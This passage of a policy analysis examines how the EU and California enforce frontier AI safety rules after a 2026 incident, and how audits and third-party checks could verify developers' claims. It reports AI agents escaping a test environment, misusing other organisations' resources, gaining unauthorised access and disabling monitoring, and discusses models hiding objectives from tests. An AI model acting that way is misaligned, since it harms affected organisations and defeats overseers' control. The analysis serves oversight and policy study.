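Observers disagree about how well California can check what developers tell it. The Carnegie report describes SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law that lets companies design their own precautions and gives public bodies the power to verify their claims. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) argues that enforcement will in practice have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The first year fits Americans for Responsible Innovation's description better. A watchdog group raised the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, and Hugging Face discovered the July attack because it was the victim. The Carnegie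 report also concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

### The AI Office's first four months

The European AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. In the new requests, the Office assumed that providers had already prepared their documents, and it asked those with the most capable models extra questions about systemic risk.

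Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that the EU's questions to AI developers were the first use of its new powers and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The AI Office also opened separate channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. These could partly make up for its small staff, because an engineer who reports a skipped test can save investigators months of work.

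The EU had some reason to look for better sources. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act. Both accounts could be right if the EU received the notice after the blog post appeared.

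In September the Commission's language became harsher. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Regnier added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that by October the AI Office had judged the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and had sent both companies requests about specific incidents. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. News of further questions came in November. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked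 about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

The Commission could open formal investigations as early as December, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the Hugging Face attack, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and the attack began during an internal test, so OpenAI could argue that the exemption applies. However, Stan reports that one of the models involved was OpenAI's flagship, Sol. The AI Office would have a stronger case if Sol was already on sale in Europe, or if the test exposed weaknesses in security that also protected OpenAI's commercial models.

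An exemption for testing keeps regulators out of ordinary research, but it works poorly for models that can escape from a test. It also slows the AI Office, which may have to show that the law applies before it can argue about whether OpenAI took enough care.

In an open letter to European leaders, which Uuk summarises, three civil society groups and several researchers asked the Commission to be ready to use all its powers, up to fines and withdrawal. They also argued that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, so the EU needs to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. So far the AI Office has mostly asked developers for more information about themselves. That is a reasonable start, but the office will find the answers hard to judge unless it can check them.

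### California's case against OpenAI

California moved from investigation to lawsuit faster. By early September, Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He already had some influence over OpenAI because he had approved its corporate restructuring the year before under a binding agreement that included security commitments. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico story, says Bonta was also watching whether the wider industry complied with consumer protection, privacy and other state laws.

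In late September, California served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for evidence (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Attorney General Bonta sued on 16 November, less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. It also says OpenAI has admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

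Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. The company allegedly answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages that described some of the incidents in general terms. If these allegations are true, the state didn't get a full list of incidents even though it had the power to demand documents and already knew what to ask for.

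The state wants civil penalties and a court order making OpenAI change its practices. Boone reports that Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from those practices.

### Why it matters that the state used general law

The caption of the complaint cites two laws that are much older and broader than SB 53. One is California's unfair competition law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other lets public officials act against a public nuisance, meaning something that endangers or seriously interferes with the community. Neither the caption nor the opening allegations mention SB 53, although it might seem the obvious law to use against a frontier developer accused of breaking its own safety policies.

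SB 53 could still enter the case. The unfair competition law covers "unlawful" practices, so the state can prove a violation by showing that a company breached another statute. Bonta's allegation that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies resembles a claim under SB 53, though it does not mention the statute.

The general laws offer stronger remedies than SB 53's fine of up to $1 million. In a nuisance case, a court can order a developer to change how it tests its models. The unfair competition law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but a court may find many violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson under this law and a related one, based on the number of misleading messages the company circulated about its pelvic mesh implants.

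Avoiding SB 53 also means the state doesn't have to make the difficult case that the models deceived OpenAI, or that the incident "materially increased catastrophic risk". Officials may also not want to risk losing the first case under a new law. Or Bonta may simply have chosen the laws that could achieve the most.

The maximum fine in SB 53 therefore understates what developers could lose in California after a safety failure. A company that skipped a safety test after weighing its cost against a $1 million fine could have to defend its profits and its freedom to run its own laboratory.

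But general law is a poor substitute for a working safety statute. California sued after OpenAI's models had attacked another company, whereas SB 53 is supposed to make developers take precautions and warn the state before anything so serious happens. An engineer can also learn almost nothing from the term "public nuisance" about how secure a test environment has to be. Like any vague rule, it could lead some companies to take too much care and others too little.

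The suit may also leave the main questions about SB 53 unanswered. The state could win by showing that OpenAI's testing was unsafe or its assurances misleading, without the court deciding how to read an ambiguous safety framework or when a developer must report a model's deception. Other developers would then have little more guidance on those duties than they had in January.

However, the two kinds of law can reinforce each other. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their precautions publicly, and the attorney general can use a false description as evidence of deception. This gives developers a good reason to describe their safeguards truthfully, but also another reason to describe them vaguely.

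California's governor seems to agree that the existing rules are not enough. In September, Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The state released its next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight on 18 November, two days after Bonta sued. Those standards could answer some questions the lawsuit leaves open, but they would also give the state more rules to enforce.

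### Action by other states

Fifteen other state attorneys general have sent OpenAI a joint letter about the same incident, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They told the company to preserve its records, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop the kind of testing that led to the attack until it can show that it can test safely. None of the fifteen states, which include Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, has a frontier safety law like California's, so they rely on consumer protection and data privacy statutes.

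The letter is only a demand, and OpenAI could refuse most of it until somebody sues. But the attorneys general have shown they may be willing to sue. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June over harm it attributes to ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's complaint combines claims of deceptive practices and public nuisance, the same combination California later chose. Boone counts at least eight states with suits of this kind over ChatGPT.

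So a developer that the three frontier AI laws don't cover can still face state enforcement. It may face many attorneys general enforcing different general laws, none of which specifies what a safety framework should contain. This fragmentation is messier than the kind critics of the state AI laws usually complain about, and preempting SB 53 would not necessarily remove it.

### Whether OpenAI was singled out

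OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and continued to work with the attorney general's office.

The complaint about unequal treatment has some basis. Anthropic's model also gained access to outside organisations, and the European AI Office has questioned both companies, but California has sued only OpenAI. The problem could still be worse at OpenAI even if it is common across the industry. Similar problems at other companies don't refute Bonta's allegations that the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading.

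A state with limited staff also has to choose which developer to pursue first. The complaint lists eight state lawyers besides Bonta, and they would struggle to handle a case against several developers at once. The study of American paper mills suggests that acting against one company can change how others behave, at least for a while. The Gujarat experiment supports concentrating on the worst offender, if the authority has identified it correctly.

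California may instead have chosen the offender it knew most about, since OpenAI had announced the July attack publicly. If developers conclude that disclosing incidents gets them sued, they may disclose less. The state could reduce that risk by treating developers that report promptly more leniently, and by asking those that disclose less how many times they have lost control of their agents.

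## Checking by outsiders compared with self-reporting

The European AI Office and California's attorney general have had to ask OpenAI about its own failures, and neither can easily tell whether the answers are complete. Outside verification, in which someone other than the company supplies or checks the facts, can change a company's behaviour even when the penalties stay the same, because it makes the authority more likely to notice a violation.

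Outside checking works well only if there is something definite to measure, the information comes from a source with no reason to lie for the company, and the checker doesn't depend on the company. These conditions hold for only some of the duties of frontier AI developers.

### Income that someone else reports

The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) groups Americans' income by how much of it a third party reports to the tax agency. These are three of its four groups:

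| Who reports the income | Examples | Share misreported | Projected tax lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third party, which also withholds tax | Wages | 1% | $9 billion |
| A third party, without withholding | Pensions, interest, dividends | 6% | $22 billion |
| Mostly or only the taxpayer | Sole traders' profits, rent, farm income | 55% | $179 billion |

The misreporting rates come from audits of tax returns for 2014 to 2016. They are still the latest because the IRS has delayed the update due in autumn 2025, according to Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*.

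The 55% figure is less certain than it looks because it depends on an adjustment to the audit results. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) explains that auditors miss some hidden income, so the IRS estimates what its best examiner would have found and adds the difference. This adjustment raises the estimated tax lost on sole traders' income from $34 billion to $80 billion a year. The IRS hasn't investigated why its auditors would miss so much. Even without the adjustment, the audits found that about 65% of sole traders had under-reported their income, by $13,500 on average, and only 28% had reported it correctly.

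Sole traders may also differ from employees in honesty or in how complicated their affairs are, so third-party reporting may not explain the whole gap. Denmark's random audits found a similar contrast under a different tax system, which makes it more likely that third-party reporting explains much of the gap.

Third-party reports also help honest taxpayers file accurately. An employee receives a form with the correct figure, while a self-employed plumber has to work out a year's profit from invoices and receipts. The IRS can't reliably separate mistakes from lies, so nobody knows how much of the difference in compliance comes from deterrence.

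Employers have little reason to help staff hide their wages, since they usually want to deduct those wages from their taxable profit. No outsider routinely reports on a frontier developer's safety tests the way employers report wages to the tax authority. The closest example so far was Hugging Face's warning to OpenAI about the July attack.

### Monitors that run all the time, and monitors that don't

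Power plants in the US acid rain programme, which began in 1995, have instruments in their smokestacks that measure sulphur dioxide continuously. The plants send hourly figures to the EPA, and each plant must hold one allowance for every ton it emits in a year. A plant that runs short owes a fixed penalty for each excess ton, originally $2,000, and must give up allowances from the following year, even if no one was at fault.

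The plant operates its own monitor, so the rules discourage it from letting the monitor fail when emissions are high. If the monitor stops working, the plant must report an estimate instead, and the more often the monitor has been out of action, the higher the estimate must be. A plant that switched off its monitor to hide a week of high emissions would probably end up paying for more pollution than it emitted.

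Nearly every plant has complied. The monitors only partly explain this, because an allowance usually cost a small fraction of the penalty. Still, the result contrasts sharply with the permit rules for "routine" repairs, which covered many of the same power plants. Owners could argue for years about what "routine" meant, but they have much less room to dispute tonnage measured by an instrument.

Monitoring works less well when people know when it will happen. Some American air quality monitors run only once every six days, on a schedule that the EPA publishes. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to show that the air was significantly worse on the other five days. Polluters seem to have cut emissions on monitored days, especially when their city was at high risk of breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on those days, which suggests that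 local governments were helping to coordinate the cuts. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the areas with the largest gaps tended to have a lot of wood product manufacturing and mining.

State and local agencies run the pollution monitors and have a stake in the results, because if an area fails the standard, the state has to draw up a plan that can include expensive controls. The EPA Office of Inspector General (2025) warned that the agencies could switch monitors off on days when they expect high pollution, and that the EPA lacks the capacity to spot this in so much data. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) presents a statistical test for such shutdowns.

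The inspector general also compared air quality when monitors were on and off. At sites that measure every third day, soot was 9% higher when the monitor was off, according to the news site Oil & Gas Watch. Nearly 36% of the sites that don't measure daily had worse air when the monitor was off. Of these sites, 18% would have failed the federal standard instead of passing it if the monitor had captured the difference. Some sites would have worse air on those days by chance, and the inspector general did not accuse any particular site of cheating.

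An AI auditor who arrives in the same month every year could have a similar problem. A developer could put its records in order and fully staff its monitoring for that month, then let both slip.

### Auditors who depend on the factories they audit

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, its most polluting factories have had to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the regulator.

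The system's rules required auditors to have technical qualifications and get a new certificate every two years, barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator ban auditors for inaccurate reports. But the factories chose and paid the auditors, and hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. Auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. A proper audit cost more than most factories paid, so some auditors probably never took the measurements.

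In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to change how auditors were chosen and paid at about half of 473 factories, selected at random. The regulator assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

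Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Auditors in the new system were 23 percentage points less likely to report falsely, which leaves a rate of about 6%. Some auditors worked in both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully in the new one, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors.

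The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest factories cut their emissions. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so those factories had the most to fear from an honest report. The experiment didn't change the penalties or the pollution limits.

This is strong evidence that an auditor's independence can change what companies do. Which part of the reform mattered most is less clear, because Duflo and colleagues introduced the parts together, though some non-experimental evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year. The result also depended on a regulator that often punished violations once it had evidence of them. In the later Gujarat experiment, doubling the number of inspections barely improved compliance, so better information seems to have mattered more than extra visits.

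### What the Illinois audit will test

Illinois's yearly audit requirement begins in January 2028. The details below come from the text the Senate passed. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no House amendments, so the enacted law should be the same.

The Illinois General Assembly gave the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe any material deviation and the reason for it. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have enough authority.

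An audit like this could catch many ordinary failures. In the earlier example, engineers trained a model further after its biological weapons tests. The auditor could compare the model in the test records with the one the company released and find that they differed.

But because the audit is procedural, the same auditor wouldn't have to say whether the biological weapons test was any good. A developer that promised ten easy questions in its framework and asked all ten has complied.

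The audit also covers only one section of the act, which deals with the safety framework, transparency reports, summaries of internal risk and the ban on misleading statements. Incident reports and whistleblower protection are in other sections. The framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, so an auditor might well come across an incident that the company should have reported, but the required audit does not include checking the incident reports themselves.

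The Illinois system has more in common with Gujarat's old system than with the reformed one:

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, reformed system | Illinois from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | The regulator, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | The factory | A central pool | The developer |
| How the fee is set | By negotiation | Flat fee, later linked to accuracy | By negotiation, but not linked to the findings |
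| Who re-checks the work | Almost nobody | Independent engineers, for 20% of readings | Nobody is required to |
| Limit on keeping the same auditor | Three years | Regulator assigns the auditor | None |

Illinois bans a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other. It also bans any payment that depends on the audit's results, so a developer can't offer a bonus for a clean report. But the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year, which gives an auditor who wants to keep a valuable client a reason to be lenient.

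Illinois auditors may still do much better than Gujarat's. A large accounting firm has a reputation to protect, and the lead auditor must sign the report. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days, so other experts can criticise the auditor's methods unless the developer has redacted the important parts. The developer chooses what to redact, but it must explain its redactions and keep the full report.

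### Proposals for closer scrutiny

In 2025, governance researchers including Jonas Schuett proposed third-party compliance reviews, in which an outsider checks whether a developer is following its own safety framework. The Illinois audit is close to a compulsory version of such a review.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to judge companies against regulations and industry best practices as well as the companies' own promises. The audit would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. It would examine the company as a whole, including models it uses only internally.

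One proposal for outside audits of AI companies sets out four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best of what outside assessors do now, and the proposal recommends it as a minimum for frontier AI. At level 2, which it recommends that leading developers reach soon, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. At level 4, an auditor could rule out major deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

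This scale would make it harder for a developer to present a light review as a thorough one. Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change. Otherwise, a yearly report could mislead people within weeks, because developers update their models often.

*Embedded assessments* go further by putting outsiders inside the company, with much the same access as its own safety staff. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note that governments already use on-site inspectors in nuclear power, banking and meat production, and they describe two early attempts in AI.

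In March 2026, one person from METR spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, staff from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

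Anthropic's case suggests that even one outsider can find things the staff have missed. The OpenAI investigation shows how much outside checking still depends on what the company allows. The chief executives of both companies have since committed to hosting embedded assessors, and Anthropic's has promised an ongoing arrangement. These are voluntary promises, so a developer could presumably end the arrangement if the reports became too embarrassing.

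To limit that kind of pressure, Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. The developer could redact sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the assessors would say if a redaction affected their conclusions. Serious problems would be reported to the company's board and, if the board did nothing, eventually to a government body.

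### Too few auditors, and too many secrets

Illinois legislators asked whether enough qualified auditors exist. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and large international accounting firms could do the work, according to the local radio station Rewind 93.5. That may be too optimistic, because an accountant can check signatures and dates, but noticing that a test was set up badly takes rarer expertise. The White House body's instruction to hire auditors by the end of this year will make the shortage more immediate.

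Because there are few AI developers, auditors depend more on each client. A specialist with three clients may not survive losing one, while an accounting firm with a thousand would. Staff may also hope for a job at the company they are auditing. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a body that audits the auditors, like the one that oversees American accounting firms. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on their clients. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the growth of auditing. But the Gujarat experiment strongly supports their position on payment.

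Giving outsiders access also creates security risks. An auditor who can read a developer's confidential files could leak them, or hackers could steal them from the auditor. Charnock and colleagues argue that having auditors work on site can reduce this danger, because the developer can keep sensitive material inside its own building. But on-site auditors are also likely to see secrets unrelated to their work. The developer can vet and supervise these auditors and limit what they take away.

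Illinois lets developers impose similar rules, including restrictions on taking notes and copying documents. These are reasonable precautions against theft, but an uncooperative developer can also use them to slow down an audit while appearing responsible. For example, an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to compare what two engineers said months apart.

### Whether tests can show that a model is safe

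A smokestack monitor measures sulphur dioxide in tons, a unit that is the same at every power plant. Even an honest auditor with full access to an AI developer has no equivalent tool, because experts don't agree on a unit of catastrophic risk or on how to estimate the probability of disaster from test results.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that testing a model's behaviour can't verify some safety claims. Most safety tests give a model a task and look at what it does. This can show that a model has a dangerous ability, or measure how often it makes a certain kind of mistake. But it can't show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during the test produces the same results as a model without one.

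A simple calculation shows when this matters. Let *h* be the chance, before testing, that a model has a hidden objective, and *q* the chance that such a model would pass the test anyway. If a model without a hidden objective always passes, the chance that a model has one after passing is:

hq / (hq + 1 − h)

Suppose *h* is 10%. If *q* is 20%, meaning the test catches most such models, a pass reduces the chance to about 2%. If *q* is 90%, the chance falls only to about 9%. If the model can always hide its objective, the chance stays at 10% however many tests it passes.

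So the argument applies most strongly to models that can recognise a test, and Seth and Sankarapu cite research in which models distinguished tests from real use. Behavioural tests still have some value, because a model that hides its objective imperfectly may reveal it, and a test that resembles ordinary work makes hiding harder. This is a good reason to use embedded assessors, who can study what models do in the company's real systems.

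Seth and Sankarapu want auditors to look inside models as well. One method trains a simple program called a linear probe to recognise patterns in a model's internal activity. They cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But deception may be rare, in which case most alarms would be false. If one response in a thousand is deceptive, a million responses would produce roughly 1,000 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones, and someone would have to investigate them all. Seth and Sankarapu accept that these methods aren't yet mature enough to rely on alone. Independent assessors also rarely get the access needed to use them.

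Seth and Sankarapu's description of the law is easier to dispute. California's SB 53 only requires a developer to follow its own framework and report the results honestly, and an auditor can check much of that. The law doesn't require proof that a model has no hidden objective, yet they count it among the laws whose safety claims independent assessors can't currently verify. They acknowledge that a company can satisfy a law through documents and internal reviews, but they worry that people will treat the documents as proof of safety. That warning is fair, and it applies to a clean audit too.

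A developer can also reduce the danger without knowing a model's goals, by limiting what the model can do. An assessor can test those limits by trying to break out of a test environment or get past a monitor, and the result is clear. A successful attempt gives the developer a specific flaw to fix. If the assessor fails, a more capable model might still succeed.

### What an outsider can check now

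Many of the duties in the frontier AI laws involve facts that an outsider could check today, although most would require access to the company:

| Question | What an outsider could compare | Can it be checked now? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer publish its framework and reports on time? | Dated copies of its website and the model's release date | Yes, by anyone |
| Did it test the version it released? | Digital fingerprints of the tested and released models | Yes, with access |
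| Did it run the promised test? | Computer logs and the testers' own records | Yes, with access |
| How much computing power did it use? | Training logs and a cloud provider's records | Mostly |
| Did it report every incident? | Logs, staff interviews and reports from victims | Only in part |
| Were the test and the safeguards good enough? | Other experts' judgement | Experts may disagree |
| Is the model free of hidden objectives? | Behavioural tests and internal probes | No |

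A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a model's weights. Changing even one weight produces a different code. A developer could record the fingerprint of the model it tests, and an auditor could compare it with the fingerprint of the released model. The auditor would find the biological weapons mistake in minutes, without having to understand biology.

Computing power is the closest match to wages, because a cloud company that rents chips to a developer has its own record of how many it supplied and for how long, just as an employer has a record of what it paid. The cloud company's record is less independent if the company is also a major investor in the developer, and no such record exists for Google, which trains models in its own data centres.

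Incident reporting is harder to check because the auditor has to look for something that may not have happened. An unreported incident proves a violation, but the auditor may not find it if the logs are incomplete. OpenAI has said that agents inside the company were able to disable monitoring, so an auditor there would have to check the logs for gaps too.

In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could have confirmed that OpenAI ran its indirect tests of the model's autonomy and recorded the results accurately. Whether those results justified leaving out the extra safeguards would still have been a matter of judgement.

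## Designing safety obligations that developers will follow

Legislators have some control over how often auditors and regulators must rely on judgement, because they choose whether a duty depends on a fact, such as a date or a log entry, or on somebody's opinion.

### When detail is worth having

In *A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules* (1995), the legal economist Louis Kaplow analysed the trade-off in making rules more detailed. A detailed rule can separate harmful from harmless conduct more accurately than a crude one. But people have to spend more to find out what it requires, courts have to spend more to apply it, and some people won't bother to learn it at all. Extra detail is worthwhile only if the gain in accuracy outweighs those costs.

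A hypothetical developer updates its model 40 times a year and pays $200,000 for each round of safety tests. Ten of the updates increase the model's dangerous capabilities. A crude rule that requires tests after every update costs the company $8 million a year. A finer rule requires tests only after updates that increase dangerous capabilities. Checking whether an update qualifies costs $50,000, or $2 million for all 40. Testing the ten that qualify costs another $2 million, so the finer rule saves the company $4 million a year.

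Now suppose staff mistakenly exempt one of the ten from testing. The company saves another $200,000 but releases a more dangerous model untested. The finer rule is then better only if the expected harm from that release is below $4.2 million. If the possible harm is $1 billion, roughly the level at which the state laws treat property damage as catastrophic, about a 1 in 240 chance of that harm cancels the saving.

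The example leaves out delay. If every round of tests held up a release by a week, the crude rule could cost far more than $8 million, and the finer one might be worth its risks. Crude rules therefore suit precautions that are quick, and cheap compared with the harm they prevent.

In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), the legal scholar Colin Diver proposed three tests of a good rule: whether its words have a clear meaning, whether people can easily apply it to a real case, and whether it produces the intended conduct. Diver's example was a rule to keep unsafe pilots out of the cockpit. An age limit of 60 is clear and easy to apply, but it grounds some healthy pilots and misses some younger ones who are unfit. A ban on pilots who pose an "unreasonable risk" fits the purpose but gives an airline very little guidance. A table combining medical results with experience might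 be clear and accurate, but it would be hard to apply.

The frontier AI laws contain the same compromises:

| Part of the law | Clear? | Easy to apply? | Matched to its purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10²⁶ operations | Yes | Mostly | Roughly, since a model trained with less computing power could also be dangerous |
| List of topics a framework must address | Yes | Yes | Poorly, since a weak promise can cover a topic |
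| "Materially increased catastrophic risk" | No | No | Yes |

Cynthia Giles, who ran the EPA's enforcement office under President Obama, argues in *Next Generation Compliance* (2022) that how officials write a rule affects compliance more than how they later enforce it. A well-designed rule makes compliance the easiest option. Inspectors can never pursue all the violations that a badly designed one creates.

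American power plants seem to support this argument, since they complied almost perfectly with the acid rain programme but allegedly violated the rules on "routine" repairs many times. But the repair rules also cost far more to obey, and companies will look harder for a way out of an expensive rule, however well drafted.

### Whether to start with principles or rules

A principle sets an aim, such as keeping AI systems safe, while a rule specifies an action, such as running a particular test before release. In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues argue that rules give more certainty and are easier to enforce, but go out of date and encourage box-ticking. They recommend starting with principles, having regulators closely supervise how developers apply them, and urgently building the regulators' expertise. The law should then probably become more specific as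 people learn which precautions work.

California has followed only part of this advice. SB 53 lets developers choose their precautions but gives the state no routine way to supervise them. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that the law provides only "disclosure of intentions", when reducing catastrophic risk requires verified compliance. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law's restraint. It argues that legislators should collect information before they impose rigid technical requirements, because experts don't yet agree on what counts as dangerous behaviour in a model.

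The Carnegie report on implementing SB 53 also treats the law as a way to gather evidence. Governments that act too early may entrench policies that don't work, but waiting leaves the public exposed. The report leaves some important details to implementation, including how specific frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

This approach works only if the state receives the evidence. The most serious known incident of 2026 began during a test, and OpenAI may have had no duty to report it. A law meant to help officials learn about AI risk needs to define incidents broadly, even if it lets developers choose their own safeguards.

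Carnegie Endowment (2024) suggested that policymakers encourage developers to improve their risk management quickly and keep revising it, instead of imposing detailed rules or waiting for the field to mature. Developers have revised their frameworks since then, but most of the changes to existing commitments that Zhu traced made them weaker, so frequent revision doesn't guarantee progress.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now wants much firmer duties. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and control over the pace of progress. Earlier in the year, he had compared frontier models to aeroplanes, which regulators can ground if they fail to meet high standards.

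The November outline would require developers to assess risks at specific points, namely every time they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Government agencies or organisations they license would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a model's release or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.

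The outline is much less specific about what "unacceptable" means. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. That would help, but officials would still have to decide how much risk was too much. The proposal therefore combines precise procedural rules with a broad safety principle. It is closer to Schuett and colleagues' approach than it first appears, though it would give regulators far more power at the start.

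Anthropic would have to follow a law imposing safety obligations and could afford to, but a smaller competitor might struggle. That is a reason to look carefully at the law's thresholds. This concern doesn't refute Amodei's main argument that careful conduct by most companies won't protect the public if one company defects.

In August, OpenAI also asked California to strengthen its rules by amending SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). California's own advisers went further in November, recommending that the state set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

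Legislators now know enough to set precise rules about who must test a model, when, and what records to keep. They know much less about which test results show that a model is safe enough to release, so a fixed number written into a statute could quickly become useless or dangerous. It would be better to leave that judgment to a regulator with the expertise to reject a weak safety case. The regulator could turn its decisions into rules once they formed a pattern.

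### Fewer duties and firmer triggers

Cutting the number of duties leaves staff with fewer things to overlook, and research on banking rules suggests it also saves money. Supervisory reporting costs European banks €19.6 billion, or about 5% of their operating expenses, according to HEC Paris. Banks said the main reason for this cost was that the requirements were hard to understand. This is good evidence about cost but only indirect evidence about violations.

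Fixed dates also let officials see when a document is late. They are hard to apply to incident reports, though, because incidents can happen at any time.

A state could discourage developers from concealing incidents by requiring every quarterly summary to give the number of incidents, even if it is zero. A developer that concealed one would then have to make a false statement, whereas today it can just say nothing. Staff might enter a zero out of habit, so a named executive should have to sign the count after checking with the teams that run the models.

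Legislators also have to decide what triggers each duty. A fixed threshold, such as an amount of computing power, leaves little room for argument, but a company can stay just below it. A purpose clause can discourage this by covering any company that acted mainly to avoid the rule. For example, a developer that planned a training run at 99% of the threshold would still be covered if its emails showed that it chose that figure to escape the law.

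The evidence for purpose clauses is mixed. British firms' creative compliance with precise rules shows why such a clause might be useful, but British accounting regulators rarely used their broad principle. A purpose clause also brings back some of the vagueness that the bright line removed. That seems acceptable if the clause affects only companies that deliberately approach the line, and if the regulator is willing to test it in court.

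### A full list of changes to each framework

A general explanation of changes can satisfy both California's law and the European Code. Zhu therefore proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and say whether each change strengthens or weakens it. A reader could then check the list against the text.

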